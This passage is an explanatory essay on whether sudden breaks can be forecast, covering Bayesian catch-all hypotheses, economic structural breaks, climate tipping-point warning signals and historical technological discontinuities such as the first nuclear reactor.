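Popper did not think he had ruled out all social prediction. He accepted that economists, for instance, may predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions. Masrani, in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, uses this to argue against admirers of Popper who dismiss every prediction about people as prophecy. One of his examples is a prediction by Javier Milei, the economist who became president of Argentina, that if the government lifted its currency controls without a strong boost to confidence, inflation would climb to about 150%, or in a bad case to around 450%. Masrani approves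 of such predictions because we can check whether the condition was met and whether the result followed. A date and a condition make a prediction easier to test, but we still need to know something about the economy to have a reason to believe it.

The inference from unpredictable knowledge to unpredictable history is also weaker than it looks, because if some causes of history are unpredictable, then some of its course is too, but perhaps not all of it. In McDonough's summary, unforeseen advances in knowledge might thwart any prediction about human development. That possibility is only a reason to be less confident in such predictions, especially about the distant future, because people can learn more in fifty years than in one.

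McDonough adds that a forecast can itself be new knowledge. Capitalists could read Karl Marx, learn what was supposed to cause their downfall, and change how they ran their businesses. This problem arises only if the people concerned see the forecast and are willing and able to prevent what it predicts. Publishing a forecast may also make it more likely to come true, as when a promising outlook for a vaccine attracts research funding.

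### Predicting the function, the date and the effect

Even if nobody can state the content of a discovery before making it, a forecaster may still be able to predict what it will do. That is often enough to predict a discontinuity, because most technology metrics measure performance. For example, someone who predicts that people will soon carry loads ten times as heavy with the same ox is predicting a discontinuity, whatever the method turns out to be. Similarly, physicists foresaw what a nuclear chain reaction would do before anyone knew which element could sustain one.

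Popper's argument doesn't rule out predicting the date either, but it suggests why dates are difficult. In 1949 American researchers showed that they could grow the polio virus in tissue other than nerve tissue, removing a serious obstacle to a vaccine. Anyone who understood this had good reason to expect one sooner, and it arrived six years later. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine against the virus that causes AIDS ready for testing in about two years. Four decades later, doctors still had none to give patients. The vaccine's function was just as clear in the second case, but nobody knew how many more discoveries it would need, because a forecaster can't count the remaining steps when some depend on ideas nobody has had.

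The intended effect of a discovery can be the easiest part to predict. The United States had about 35,000 cases of polio in 1953, so a working vaccine given to everyone would prevent roughly that many a year. By 1957 there were about 5,600. Such a prediction can be conditional on someone finding a vaccine, and Popper allowed conditional predictions. Side effects are harder to predict. Someone who predicted a better way to move stones would hardly have predicted the water mill or the clock, which also use wheels.

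We can sometimes predict the combined effect of many discoveries without predicting any one of them. Suppose 100 teams are trying to raise crop yields, and each has a 30% chance of finding something that adds one unit. We can't say which teams will succeed or what they will find. But if their chances are independent, the total gain will be about 30 units, and about 95% of the time it will be between 21 and 39. Suppose instead that a single team has a 30% chance of finding something that adds 100 units. The average gain is still 30, but the actual gain will be either 0 or 100.

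A trend can be smooth even though every discovery behind it is a surprise, because the surprises average out. Popper's argument is therefore a bigger problem for predicting jumps than for predicting trends. When progress depends on one large discovery, there are no others to average it out.

### Ten per cent for something not on the list

The same problem arises in probability theory. Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence. To use it, a forecaster needs a list of hypotheses and a likelihood for each, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. She cannot give a likelihood to a hypothesis that nobody has formulated, because she doesn't know what it predicts. But she can add "something else" to the list, which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis, and reserve some probability for it.

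Suppose a doctor in 1970 wonders what researchers will eventually find to be the main cause of stomach ulcers. She assigns a 60% probability to excess acid, 30% to stress, and 10% to something else. The main cause is a bacterium, which Barry Marshall and Robin Warren identified in the early 1980s. Others had suspected bacteria much earlier, but the doctor hasn't heard of this.

Because she gives a 10% chance to the answer being neither acid nor stress, she should be no more than 90% confident that it is one of them. She should be willing to pay up to £10 for a bet that returns £100 if it is neither. She also has a reason to prefer research that would be useful whatever the cause turns out to be.

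The doctor can't tell from a 10% probability of an unlisted cause when the discovery will come or what it will be worth. Suppose a company is about to spend £50 million on a factory for acid-reducing drugs. If an unlisted cause would make the factory worthless, the expected loss is 10% of £50 million, or £5 million. But the doctor can't know that it would. Doctors now usually treat the infection with antibiotics and an acid-reducing drug, so the factory might have done well.

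New evidence raises another problem. Suppose the doctor learns that most patients with stomach ulcers produce a normal amount of acid. She thinks there was a 10% chance of this finding if acid is the main cause, and a 40% chance if stress is. To revise her probabilities, she also needs to estimate the chance of this finding if the cause is something she hasn't thought of. The table shows her revised probabilities for three possible estimates.

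| Chance of the finding if the cause is unlisted | Acid | Stress | Something not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| 40% | 27% | 55% | 18% |
| 100% | 21% | 43% | 36% |

Stress was half as likely as acid before, and in every row it is now twice as likely. So she can still compare the hypotheses she has thought of. But the probability of an unlisted cause could be anything from 0% to 36%, and she can't work out from the evidence alone whether to raise or lower it from 10%.

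The doctor could have estimated the 10% by checking how often, in past cases, the answers to questions like hers turned out not to be on the list. If the answer was missing in 3 cases out of 30, then 10% is a reasonable figure, although with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. She doesn't need to know how much knowledge remains undiscovered. Rescher points out that we have no way to estimate that comparable to the way we can estimate undiscovered gold from the size of the earth.

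Statisticians can use past observations to estimate the chance that the next one will be something new. The British mathematician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If someone catches 100 butterflies at random and 10 of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 10 in 100. The method requires no description of the missing species, but it assumes that each catch is a random draw from the same population. Scientific discoveries do not fit this assumption well, because each one changes what people look for next.

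Now suppose a colleague suggests to the doctor that bacteria might cause ulcers. The doctor can move part of the reserve, say 6 of the 10 percentage points, to the new hypothesis. She can also estimate the chance that patients would have normal acid levels if this hypothesis were true, which she couldn't do before. If she puts that chance at 80%, the probability of the bacterial hypothesis becomes 18% to 21%, depending on what she assumes about the 4 points still in reserve.

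However, a fixed reserve can be too small. When the doctor first hears of bacteria, she may want to give them a probability of 30%, but she has only 10% in reserve. To avoid this problem, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, in *New theory about old evidence* (2016), leave the probability of the catch-all, and the likelihood of evidence under it, as unknowns. Alternatively, all the probabilities can be conditional on the answer being among the hypotheses formulated so far. Both methods represent the forecaster's ignorance more accurately, but neither gives her the probability of a surprise, which is what someone worried about an unforeseen discovery most wants.

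Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that a new hypothesis can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, going into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You had not thought of this, and it makes good friendship more likely relative to an affair, although you had already considered both.

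## What must be known in advance for a break to be foreseen?

With the right information, a forecaster may be able to put useful odds on a coming break even if she can't describe it in detail. Castle and colleagues hold that a break is unpredictable only relative to what somebody knows, and they list six conditions that must all be met to forecast one. The table applies these conditions to the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004, which followed an undersea earthquake off Sumatra, and to the financial crisis of 2007–2010.

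| Condition | The tsunami, once the earthquake had struck | The financial crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The break is predictable | Yes, because the waves needed time to cross the ocean | Partly, because some causes had built up for years but others were decisions nobody had yet taken |
| Relevant information exists | Yes: the location, speed and force of the waves | Yes for some causes, such as risky mortgages and heavy borrowing |
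| Forecasters have it in time | No, because the Indian Ocean had no warning system | Partly, because huge loans outside the banks' balance sheets came to light only later |
| The forecasting model uses it | Yes, as in the Pacific | Doubtful, as always in economics |
| There is a way to choose the right model | Yes, from physics | Economists disagree about how to do it |
| The forecast is usefully accurate | Yes, within fairly small margins of time and place | No, because the margins of error are very wide |

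People could have foreseen the tsunami with equipment already in use in the Pacific, where scientists had been forecasting arrival times for years. The waves took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka, and the only missing condition was that nobody had put the necessary instruments in the Indian Ocean. The earthquake itself was much harder to foresee. Researchers later showed that instruments could have measured the stress along the fault, but nobody had that information at the time, so people could not have foreseen it then.

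Information is no use without a model, meaning some idea of what the information implies. On a beach in Thailand, many tourists saw the sea behaving oddly before the tsunami arrived, but few knew what it meant. Tilly Smith, a ten-year-old from England, had learned about tsunamis in a geography lesson two weeks earlier. She realised what was coming, and people left the beach in time.

The financial crisis is a harder case because it depended partly on what officials decided. In March 2008 the US authorities helped JPMorgan take over Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. In September they let Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, go bankrupt, which made the crisis much worse. In 2007, an economist with perfect data on mortgages could have warned that banks were fragile, but could hardly have known which ones the government would save.

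Economists also have many possible explanations to choose from. If a researcher tests 1,000 irrelevant variables at a 5% error rate, about 50 will pass by chance. At 0.1%, only about one will. Castle and colleagues use software that searches this strictly, and they consider the choice of model one of the less doubtful steps. But even a strict search can find only variables whose effects already show in the data.

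Whether a break occurs can depend on the model. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, give the example of a series that starts to behave differently at a certain date. A model with fixed coefficients breaks at that date, but a model with an extra term that switches on at the same moment doesn't. The term is easy to add afterwards, but to add it beforehand a forecaster would have to know that something was going to change, and when. Clements and Hendry think some such events will always be essentially unknowable in advance.

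### Why causes of sudden shifts are hard to use

Castle and colleagues separate the regular forces behind ordinary variation from the causes of sudden shifts, such as the law of 1984 that changed how much money people in Britain wanted to hold. In simplified form, they write a forecast as

expected value = *h*₀(regular forces) + *h*₁(causes of shifts)

In most periods the second part is zero, which makes it very hard to estimate. Past data can show how people respond to interest rates, which change all the time, but not how they respond to a law that has never existed. A forecaster has to look for that evidence elsewhere, perhaps in another country where a similar break has already happened. In the British case, David Hendry and Neil Ericsson used a curve that Hendry and two other economists had fitted to American data, describing how people gradually learned about a similar change. The curve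 helped them forecast the course of the break, but not its date.

Castle and colleagues suggest several places to look for signs of a coming shift, but none has worked very well so far. Leading indicators, series that are supposed to turn before the economy does, have an unimpressive record. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, combine what many bettors know, but the bettors seem to assume that no sudden shift is coming. Counts of internet searches have markedly improved forecasts of swine flu cases, presumably because people look up their symptoms before official figures come out, but these counts detect a change that is already under way.

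They admit they have "no positive and clear-cut economic examples" of someone forecasting a break before it occurred. Their examples of progress, with tsunamis and volcanoes, come from sciences whose subject matter does not react to forecasts. In economics, the six conditions are therefore better for diagnosing failures than as a tested method for avoiding them.

### After a break has begun

A forecaster who fails to predict a break can still limit the errors that follow. Castle and colleagues simulate a series that keeps 80% of its value from one period to the next, plus random noise. Another variable then starts to add an average of 4 units a period, and the series begins to climb from 0 towards 20. The table compares three ways to forecast the series one period ahead, leaving out the noise.

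| Period after the break | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 4 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| Forecast from the old model | 0 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Old model plus its last error | 0 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| Same value as last period | 0 | 4 | 7.2 | 9.8 |

None of the methods predicts the first 4 units. The old model then makes the same mistake every period, because it keeps forecasting a fall back towards zero. Adding the last error to the next forecast removes the mistake after one period, even if the forecaster doesn't know what caused it.

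Adjusting the next forecast by the size of the last miss also carries over the random error in that miss. If there was no break, this makes the typical error about 41% larger. The correction is worth making when the break is bigger than the usual random error, but after a single bad miss it is hard to know whether there has been a break.

A kink takes a little longer to recognise, because forecasts from the old line are nearly right at first and get worse each period. In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry identify a kink by a run of forecast errors that grow in the same direction. Their simulations suggest that forecasters can detect a kink and correct for it after two or three periods, and they illustrate the method with British money demand after the change in the law. Two or three periods is less than a year for quarterly data, but 20 to 30 years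 for a metric measured once a decade.

### Can a smooth cause produce a jump?

Sudden shifts can have gradual causes, so a forecaster cannot concentrate only on news of new laws, inventions and wars. The pan of water showed that steady heating can produce a kink, and an example from Castle and colleagues' chapter shows that gradual change can also produce a jump.

Suppose a bank has assets of £100 million, mostly loans, and owes its depositors £95 million. If the assets lose 1% of their value, the bank stays open. After five such losses, its assets are worth £95.1 million and it is only just solvent. A sixth loss, no larger than the others, leaves it owing more than it owns, and it has to close. Castle and colleagues suggest Lehman Brothers as a possible real example, since its net worth was less than 5% of its assets.

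When the bank closes, its lending drops suddenly to zero. This drop needs no new cause, because the rule that insolvent banks must close was in force all along. The principle that a sudden change in an effect requires a sudden change in its causes therefore holds only where effects stay roughly proportional to causes.

Anyone with the bank's accounts can work out its threshold, but most thresholds are less obvious. Castle and colleagues say that estimating one from data requires at least one past shift and a threshold that doesn't move afterwards. Even this may not be enough. When they fitted a model of the correct form to artificial data from a process with a threshold, it could forecast considerably better than simple methods just before a break if the threshold was moderate. But simple methods were often preferable when breaks were small or when they were large and rare, and large, rare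 breaks are usually the ones people most want to foresee.

### Slow loss of stability, random shocks and rapid change

Even if nobody knows where a threshold is, it might be possible to tell that a system is approaching it. Climate scientists and ecologists have studied this in systems with tipping points, where a lake, a forest or an ocean current can move abruptly from one state to another. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways this can happen. The system may slowly lose stability, a random shock may push it out of a stable state, or conditions may change too fast for it to follow.

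A standard equation for slow loss of stability is

d*x*/d*t* = −*x*² − *μ*

where *x* is the state of the system and *μ* is some outside condition, such as the amount of fresh water flowing into an ocean. When *μ* is −1, the system rests at *x* = 1. If something pushes it down to 0.5 it climbs back, but if something pushes it below −1 it keeps falling. As *μ* rises, the resting point and the point of no return move towards each other. At *μ* = −0.25 they are at 0.5 and −0.5, and at *μ* = −0.01 they are at 0.1 and −0.1. At *μ* = 0 they meet, and the system has nowhere left to rest. However slowly *μ* was rising, *x* then plunges.

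Random shocks can cause the same plunge even if *μ* stays at −0.25. One unusually large disturbance, or an unlucky run of small ones, can carry *x* below −0.5. Ashwin and colleagues, following earlier researchers, call this kind of tipping "intrinsically unpredictable".

A forecaster may know a break's hazard rate, which is the probability that it happens in the next period if it has not happened yet, without being able to predict its date. In one study of a simple climate model, random switches between a warm and a cold Earth happen about once every 100,000 years on average. This implies a probability of roughly 0.1% a century, but gives no way to tell which century a switch will happen in.

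Rapid change can tip a system that is stable throughout. A system might, for example, close a tenth of the gap between itself and a moving resting point each year. If the resting point moves by 0.5 units a year, the gap settles at 5 units, because a tenth of 5 is 0.5, but at 1 unit a year the gap grows towards 10. If the system cannot recover once the gap reaches 8, only the faster change tips it, even if both move the resting point to the same place.

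In a simple model of the Earth's temperature with no random shocks, Ashwin and colleagues smoothly moved the parameters that control how much sunlight the planet reflects from one setting to another. At a rate of 0.18 per year, the temperature strayed from its resting point and came back, but at 0.19 it never came back. A smooth change can thus cause a jump even when no stable state disappears, and someone who checked only whether the final conditions were safe would not foresee it.

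### Fluctuations before a threshold

A system that is slowly losing its stability should give some warning. The forces that pull it back to its resting point weaken, so it takes longer to recover from small disturbances, an effect researchers call critical slowing down. In the equation above, a small disturbance takes ten times as long to fade at *μ* = −0.01 as at *μ* = −1.

Nobody has to disturb the system on purpose, since weather and other random events do so all the time. If *x* is now the distance from the resting point, a simple model of its fluctuations is

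*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* · *x*(*t*) + noise

Here *a* is the share of a disturbance that remains after one period. As the system loses stability, *a* gets closer to 1 and the variance of *x*, its average squared distance from its mean, grows. If the noise has a variance of 1, the variance *V* of *x* settles where *V* = *a*²*V* + 1, so *V* = 1 ÷ (1 − *a*²).

| *a* | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
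| Periods until half a disturbance has faded | 1 | 1.9 | 6.6 | 69 |
| Variance of *x* | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 50.3 |

The noise is equally strong in every column. The fluctuations grow only because old disturbances have not faded when new ones arrive. For the same reason, each value becomes more like the one before it. The correlation between neighbouring values, called autocorrelation, equals *a* in this model. Researchers therefore look for variance and autocorrelation rising together.

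Random shocks give no such warning because *a* does not change. If *a* stays at 0.5, *x* will be below −5 in only about one period in 130,000. If the system cannot recover once *x* falls below −5, it will probably last a very long time, and its variance will stay at 1.33 until it collapses. The size of the fluctuations would therefore not show whether the collapse was a decade or a thousand years away.

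When *a* is 0.9, *x* will be below −5 in about one period in 70. An ordinary disturbance may therefore cause a system that is losing stability to collapse well before it reaches the threshold. A forecaster who extrapolates *a* to 1 may then predict a date that is too late.

The warning can also come too late. In *Predicting tipping points*, Lohmann (2026) simulates the equation with added noise and *μ* rising steadily from −1 to 1. Across 10,000 runs, variance and autocorrelation rise strongly just before *x* plunges, but by then *μ* has long since passed the threshold. A real ocean or forest provides only one run, so researchers have to estimate the variance from short stretches of data and subtract the underlying trend, which weakens the signal further.

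### How often is the warning false?

In 1968 the Supreme Court of California reversed a conviction because of a mistake about probability. An expert had calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower courts took this to mean that the man who matched it was almost certainly guilty. But in a city of millions somebody else might match too, so a small chance that an innocent person would match does not imply a small chance that a matching person is innocent.

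In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) argue that researchers risk a similar mistake when they test warning signals on past collapses. They simulated a population of animals that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept conditions constant, so the population never became less stable, but it still collapsed by chance in 266 of 1,000 simulations. In many of those 266, variance or autocorrelation rose beforehand, as if the population had been approaching a threshold. This happened because a stable population can die out only through a run of bad luck, which looks like a large, slow fluctuation.

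Boettiger and Hastings argue that these warnings were wrong even though a collapse followed, because at the time a collapse was still unlikely and a strong pull was drawing the population back to its usual size. When they instead fitted an explicit model of a system approaching a threshold, it produced no false alarms in the 266 runs, though they do not claim that this method is immune to the problem. In their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they accept that purely random transitions may never be detectable.

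The same problem affects some of the most impressive evidence for warning signals. *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008) examines eight sudden changes in the distant past. One case uses sediment from the tropical Pacific, and *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes it as an excellent prediction of the end of the "greenhouse" climate about 34 million years ago. But researchers chose these records because an abrupt change had occurred. A fair test would also include long periods without abrupt change, to see how often the same signal appears in them.

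An experiment avoids this bias. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), ecologists gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared while the food web was reorganising, more than a year before the change was complete. This is good evidence that the signals can precede a real transition. However, the ecologists already knew that the added predators were slowly pushing the lake towards a new state, while a forecaster usually has to work out from the signals whether anything is doing so.

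The value of a warning also depends on how common it is to be close to a threshold. Suppose 20 of 1,000 lakes are close to a threshold, and a test gives a warning for 90% of those and 10% of the others. The test will give 18 correct warnings and 98 false alarms, so a lake with a warning has only about a 16% chance of being close to a threshold. If 200 of the lakes were close to a threshold, the chance would be about 69%.

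Nobody has a reliable figure for how common ecological thresholds are. The review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) describes a large analysis of field data in which researchers rarely detected a threshold-like response to a small change. Such thresholds may be rare, or most ecological records may be too short and noisy to show them.

A stricter test would give fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), also by Boettiger and Hastings, recommends estimating both kinds of error for the data at hand before trusting a signal. Even then, a warning with no collapse after it is not always a mistake, because people may have prevented the collapse by acting on the warning. Castle and colleagues compare this to a driver who has her brakes repaired and soon afterwards has to make an emergency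 stop. She doesn't conclude that the repair was unnecessary because there was no accident.

### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The best-known attempt to use warning signals to predict when a break will happen concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation. This system of currents carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the north, the water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. The salt helps the water sink by making it denser. If the circulation weakens, it brings less salt north, which may weaken it further. Fresh water from melting ice could start this process, and many scientists worry that the circulation would then shut down.

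Lenton (2011) points out that early warning can mean knowing that an event could occur, judging that it is becoming more likely, or forecasting its date. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, tried to forecast the date. Nobody measured the circulation continuously before 2004, so they used sea-surface temperatures going back to 1870 as a stand-in. They fitted a model in which the circulation approaches a threshold, then extrapolated it to estimate that the collapse would come around the middle of this century, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095.

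An estimate like this depends heavily on the model. Suppose a system's recovery speed falls from 2 to 1 over a century while the pressure on it grows steadily. Two models can fit both measurements exactly but give different dates for when the speed will reach zero. In the equation d*x*/d*t* = −*x*² − *μ*, the square of the speed falls linearly, from 4 to 1 over the century, so it will reach zero in another 33 years. Lohmann explains that some simple models of the Atlantic lose stability in a different way, in which the speed itself falls linearly and would reach zero in another 100 years.

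In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues argued, in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, that the predicted tipping date also depends on the choice of temperature data and the method used to fill gaps in old records. Their estimates for the Atlantic ranged from 2050 to 8065.

Other researchers have focused on whether the circulation is losing stability at all. In *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2023) made the circulation tip in a detailed climate model. They found that the usual statistical signals depended on which period before the collapse they analysed. They propose watching how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic, which reaches a minimum as the tipping point approaches. This signal is more clearly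 connected to the mechanism, since fresh water weakens the circulation.

*Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports a loss of stability in the same part of the North Atlantic in both observations and climate models. The models match the observations only when their warming exceeds the Paris Agreement's goal. The paper infers that the models make the circulation too stable, and that the real one could tip much earlier than they project. But the mismatch could also mean the observed signal exaggerates the danger.

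Lohmann doubts that researchers have been measuring the right things. In several climate models, the strength of the circulation shows no warning signal before a collapse, so even a measurement that tracked its strength perfectly might be useless for prediction. Researchers who searched simulated collapses for places with growing fluctuations found just as many places where the fluctuations shrank. Searching so many places makes it easy to find a signal in one of them.

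Even a genuine signal of critical slowing down would not show whether the whole Atlantic circulation was about to collapse. In some simple models, the circulation can stop in one part of the northern Atlantic and continue in another, and critical slowing down could precede this smaller change too. Researchers need a realistic ocean model to tell the two apart. Lohmann calls this a catch-22, because the statistical signals were attractive for seeming to work without such a model. Researchers also cannot test the method on past collapses caused by greenhouse gas emissions, because there have been none.

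The circulation could still collapse within the next two centuries as carbon dioxide rises, according to some current climate models. Lohmann accepts that warning signals can be part of the evidence when theory, models and observations agree. He also notes that a system may stay in its old state for a long and unpredictable time after passing a threshold. If people reversed the change in conditions during that time, the system might recover, so even a warning that came too late to avoid the threshold could leave time to prevent a collapse.

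## Which past technological breaks were foreseen?

Technology has had many breaks, and for some of them there is a record of what people expected beforehand. AI Impacts set out to collect such breaks and had examined 37 trends by 2020, according to Grace (an accompanying page counts 38). It found ten events that clearly put a metric more than a century ahead of its earlier trend.

| Year | Event | Metric | Years of progress at the old rate |
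|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop Atlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
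| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Another 53 events were smaller or less certain. Five were clear jumps of ten to a hundred years. The other 48 beat the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too unclear for this to be strong evidence of a jump. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in some famous cases, including American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived and the energy of particle accelerators.

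### How common are large jumps?

Of the trends AI Impacts examined, 32% had at least one large, clear jump. AI Impacts warns that its figures are at best a loose upper bound for technologies in general, because it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Counted in other ways, large, clear jumps made up 1.4% of new data points and occurred about once per thousand years in an average trend. Elsewhere AI Impacts calls the base rate for large discontinuities "extremely low".

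Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities, and read a little about each. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24% of the sample. With only 50 cases, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. Sempere's judgement could also be wrong, and he admits that his interest in the subject may have led him to see too many discontinuities. He guesses that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 in 50, or roughly 10%.

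Sempere also estimates a yearly rate. Excluding printing, the technologies with a big discontinuity had their first one after 88 years on average, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. This suggests a chance of about 1% a year, but only for technologies that will have a big discontinuity, because the average excludes those that never had one. For a technology picked at random, he multiplies this 1% by the 10% chance that it will have one at all, and gets 0.1% a year.

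Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, starts from about 5% in a written discussion by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. His 5% is for a sudden leap in impact when AI reaches roughly human level. He illustrates the reasoning with an imaginary group of 20 technologies, of which only nuclear weapons made such a leap. Replying to Sempere, he accepted 24% as a reasonable chance that a field has a big discontinuity at some point in its history, but gave four reasons to go much lower for AI:

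- The break would have to come at one particular point on the curve.
- People had already worked on AI for 60 years, and had probably found many of the easy gains.
- Nobody could point to anything that should cause a jump.
- The jump in question was far larger than most of those on Sempere's list.

The two figures measure different things, so both could be right. Shah also objected that some of Sempere's cases, such as the first aeroplane, were simply the first of their kind. AI Impacts treats such cases separately.

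Rob Bensinger, another participant, doubted that base rates are much use once we know something about the mechanism. Suppose an alien tells someone in 1800 that new physics will make it possible to build bombs that destroy cities. Records of how ships and buildings had grown would be almost no help in estimating how powerful the bombs could be. Shah agreed that entirely new physics would be a reason to move away from 5%. A base rate is a starting point for people with no specific knowledge of a technology, and the people closest to past breaks often had a good deal of that knowledge.

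### From "moonshine" to the first reactor

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Physicists at the time put far more energy into bombarding nuclei than they got out. Rutherford was right about those methods but wrongly assumed that there would be no others.

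That same month, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of one while crossing a London street, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies). If a neutron could break up a nucleus and release two more neutrons, those two could break up two more nuclei, and so on. Szilard patented this chain reaction and by 1934 anticipated its use in explosives. By 1936, according to AI Impacts, he had persuaded the British authorities to keep the patent secret. In a 2014 interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, his biographer William Lanouette also credits him with the theory of critical mass, the amount of material below which too many neutrons escape to sustain the reaction.

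Szilard foresaw that a nuclear explosive might be possible, but he did not know which element would work and had no way to estimate a date. People cite him as someone who predicted a disruptive technology years in advance, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a study by Grace that checked the story. In December 1938, after years of failed experiments, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty that his patent no longer seemed worth keeping. That month, chemists in Berlin found evidence that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. He heard the news in January and withdrew his letter.

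Ord's (2022) history of the atomic bomb lists what was needed to build it, including fission, the idea of a bomb using fast neutrons and uranium-235, a way to separate that isotope from ordinary uranium, and a major political commitment. In 1934 Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but almost nothing else on the list.

Early in 1939 the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi, who was better placed than almost anyone to judge, about a chain reaction in uranium. Fermi first answered "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, he said he meant that there was a remote possibility, which he put at 10%. That was a defensible estimate, although people tell the story as an example of an expert failing to see what was coming. Physicists could easily calculate the energy released when a nucleus split, but nobody had yet shown that splitting released enough spare neutrons to keep a reaction going. Physics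 World's *Leo Szilard* describes how, within months, three groups found evidence that it might. One was in Paris and two were at Columbia University, where Fermi led one group and Szilard worked in the other. Anyone who knew their results had good reason to raise the estimate well above 10%.

Whether a reaction sustains itself depends on the neutron multiplication factor, *k*, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If each split nucleus releases 2.5 neutrons on average, and 40% of these split another nucleus, *k* is 1. The table shows what happens to 1,000 neutrons.

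| Generations | *k* = 0.99 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 366 | 1,000 | 2,705 |
| 500 | 7 | 1,000 | 145,000 |
| 1,000 | almost certainly none | 1,000 | 21 million |

As in Yudkowsky's comparison with an intelligence explosion, the outcome depends on whether *k* is above or below 1. Well below 1, a difference of 0.02 would hardly matter. The original 1,000 neutrons lead to a total of 2,000 at *k* = 0.50 and 2,083 at *k* = 0.52, including the original 1,000.

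In 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago built the first reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium, one layer at a time. Even below the threshold, a pile multiplies the stray neutrons that uranium releases naturally. If the source is steady, the neutron count settles at

count = source ÷ (1 − *k*)

The neutron count rises ever more steeply as *k* approaches 1, which makes it hard to extrapolate. But 1 ÷ count falls in a straight line as *k* rises, and reaches zero at *k* = 1. Fermi's team measured the neutrons as the pile grew, plotted a quantity of this kind against the number of layers, and extended the line until it reached zero, at the 56th or 57th layer.

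Fermi's team finished the reactor's 57th layer on the night of 1 December, with control rods inside to absorb neutrons. The next day they drew out the last rod a little at a time. After each step Fermi calculated where the neutron count would level off, and it leveled off there. Before the final step he announced that the count would keep climbing. It did, doubling about every two minutes, with the neutron multiplication factor *k* at roughly 1.0006.

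The neutron count follows the same sort of curve as the warship tonnages that seemed to be heading for infinity in about 1869. Fermi knew why his curve should keep its shape up to the threshold and what would happen beyond it, but nobody has found a reason for the shape of the warship curve. What happened at the threshold was still a break, even though Fermi predicted it by extrapolating a trend he understood.

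The size of the jump in explosive power was easier to predict than its date. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), Grace notes that nuclear reactions typically store about 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones. Even the least energetic nuclear fuel stores about a thousand times as much as the most energetic chemical fuel. So anyone who thought that a nuclear explosive would work had reason to expect a very large jump. In a 1939 letter drafted by Szilard, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that one bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, but that such bombs might be too heavy for aircraft. They turned out to be light enough to carry by air. Had they weighed ten times as much, they would still have had about 450 times the power of TNT per kilogram, rather than 4,500 times, compared with the old record of about 2.

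That forecast would not have applied to cost. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that additional early nuclear bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton, both in 2014 dollars. The evidence is weak, but it shows no jump in explosive power per dollar.

### A theory that pointed the wrong way

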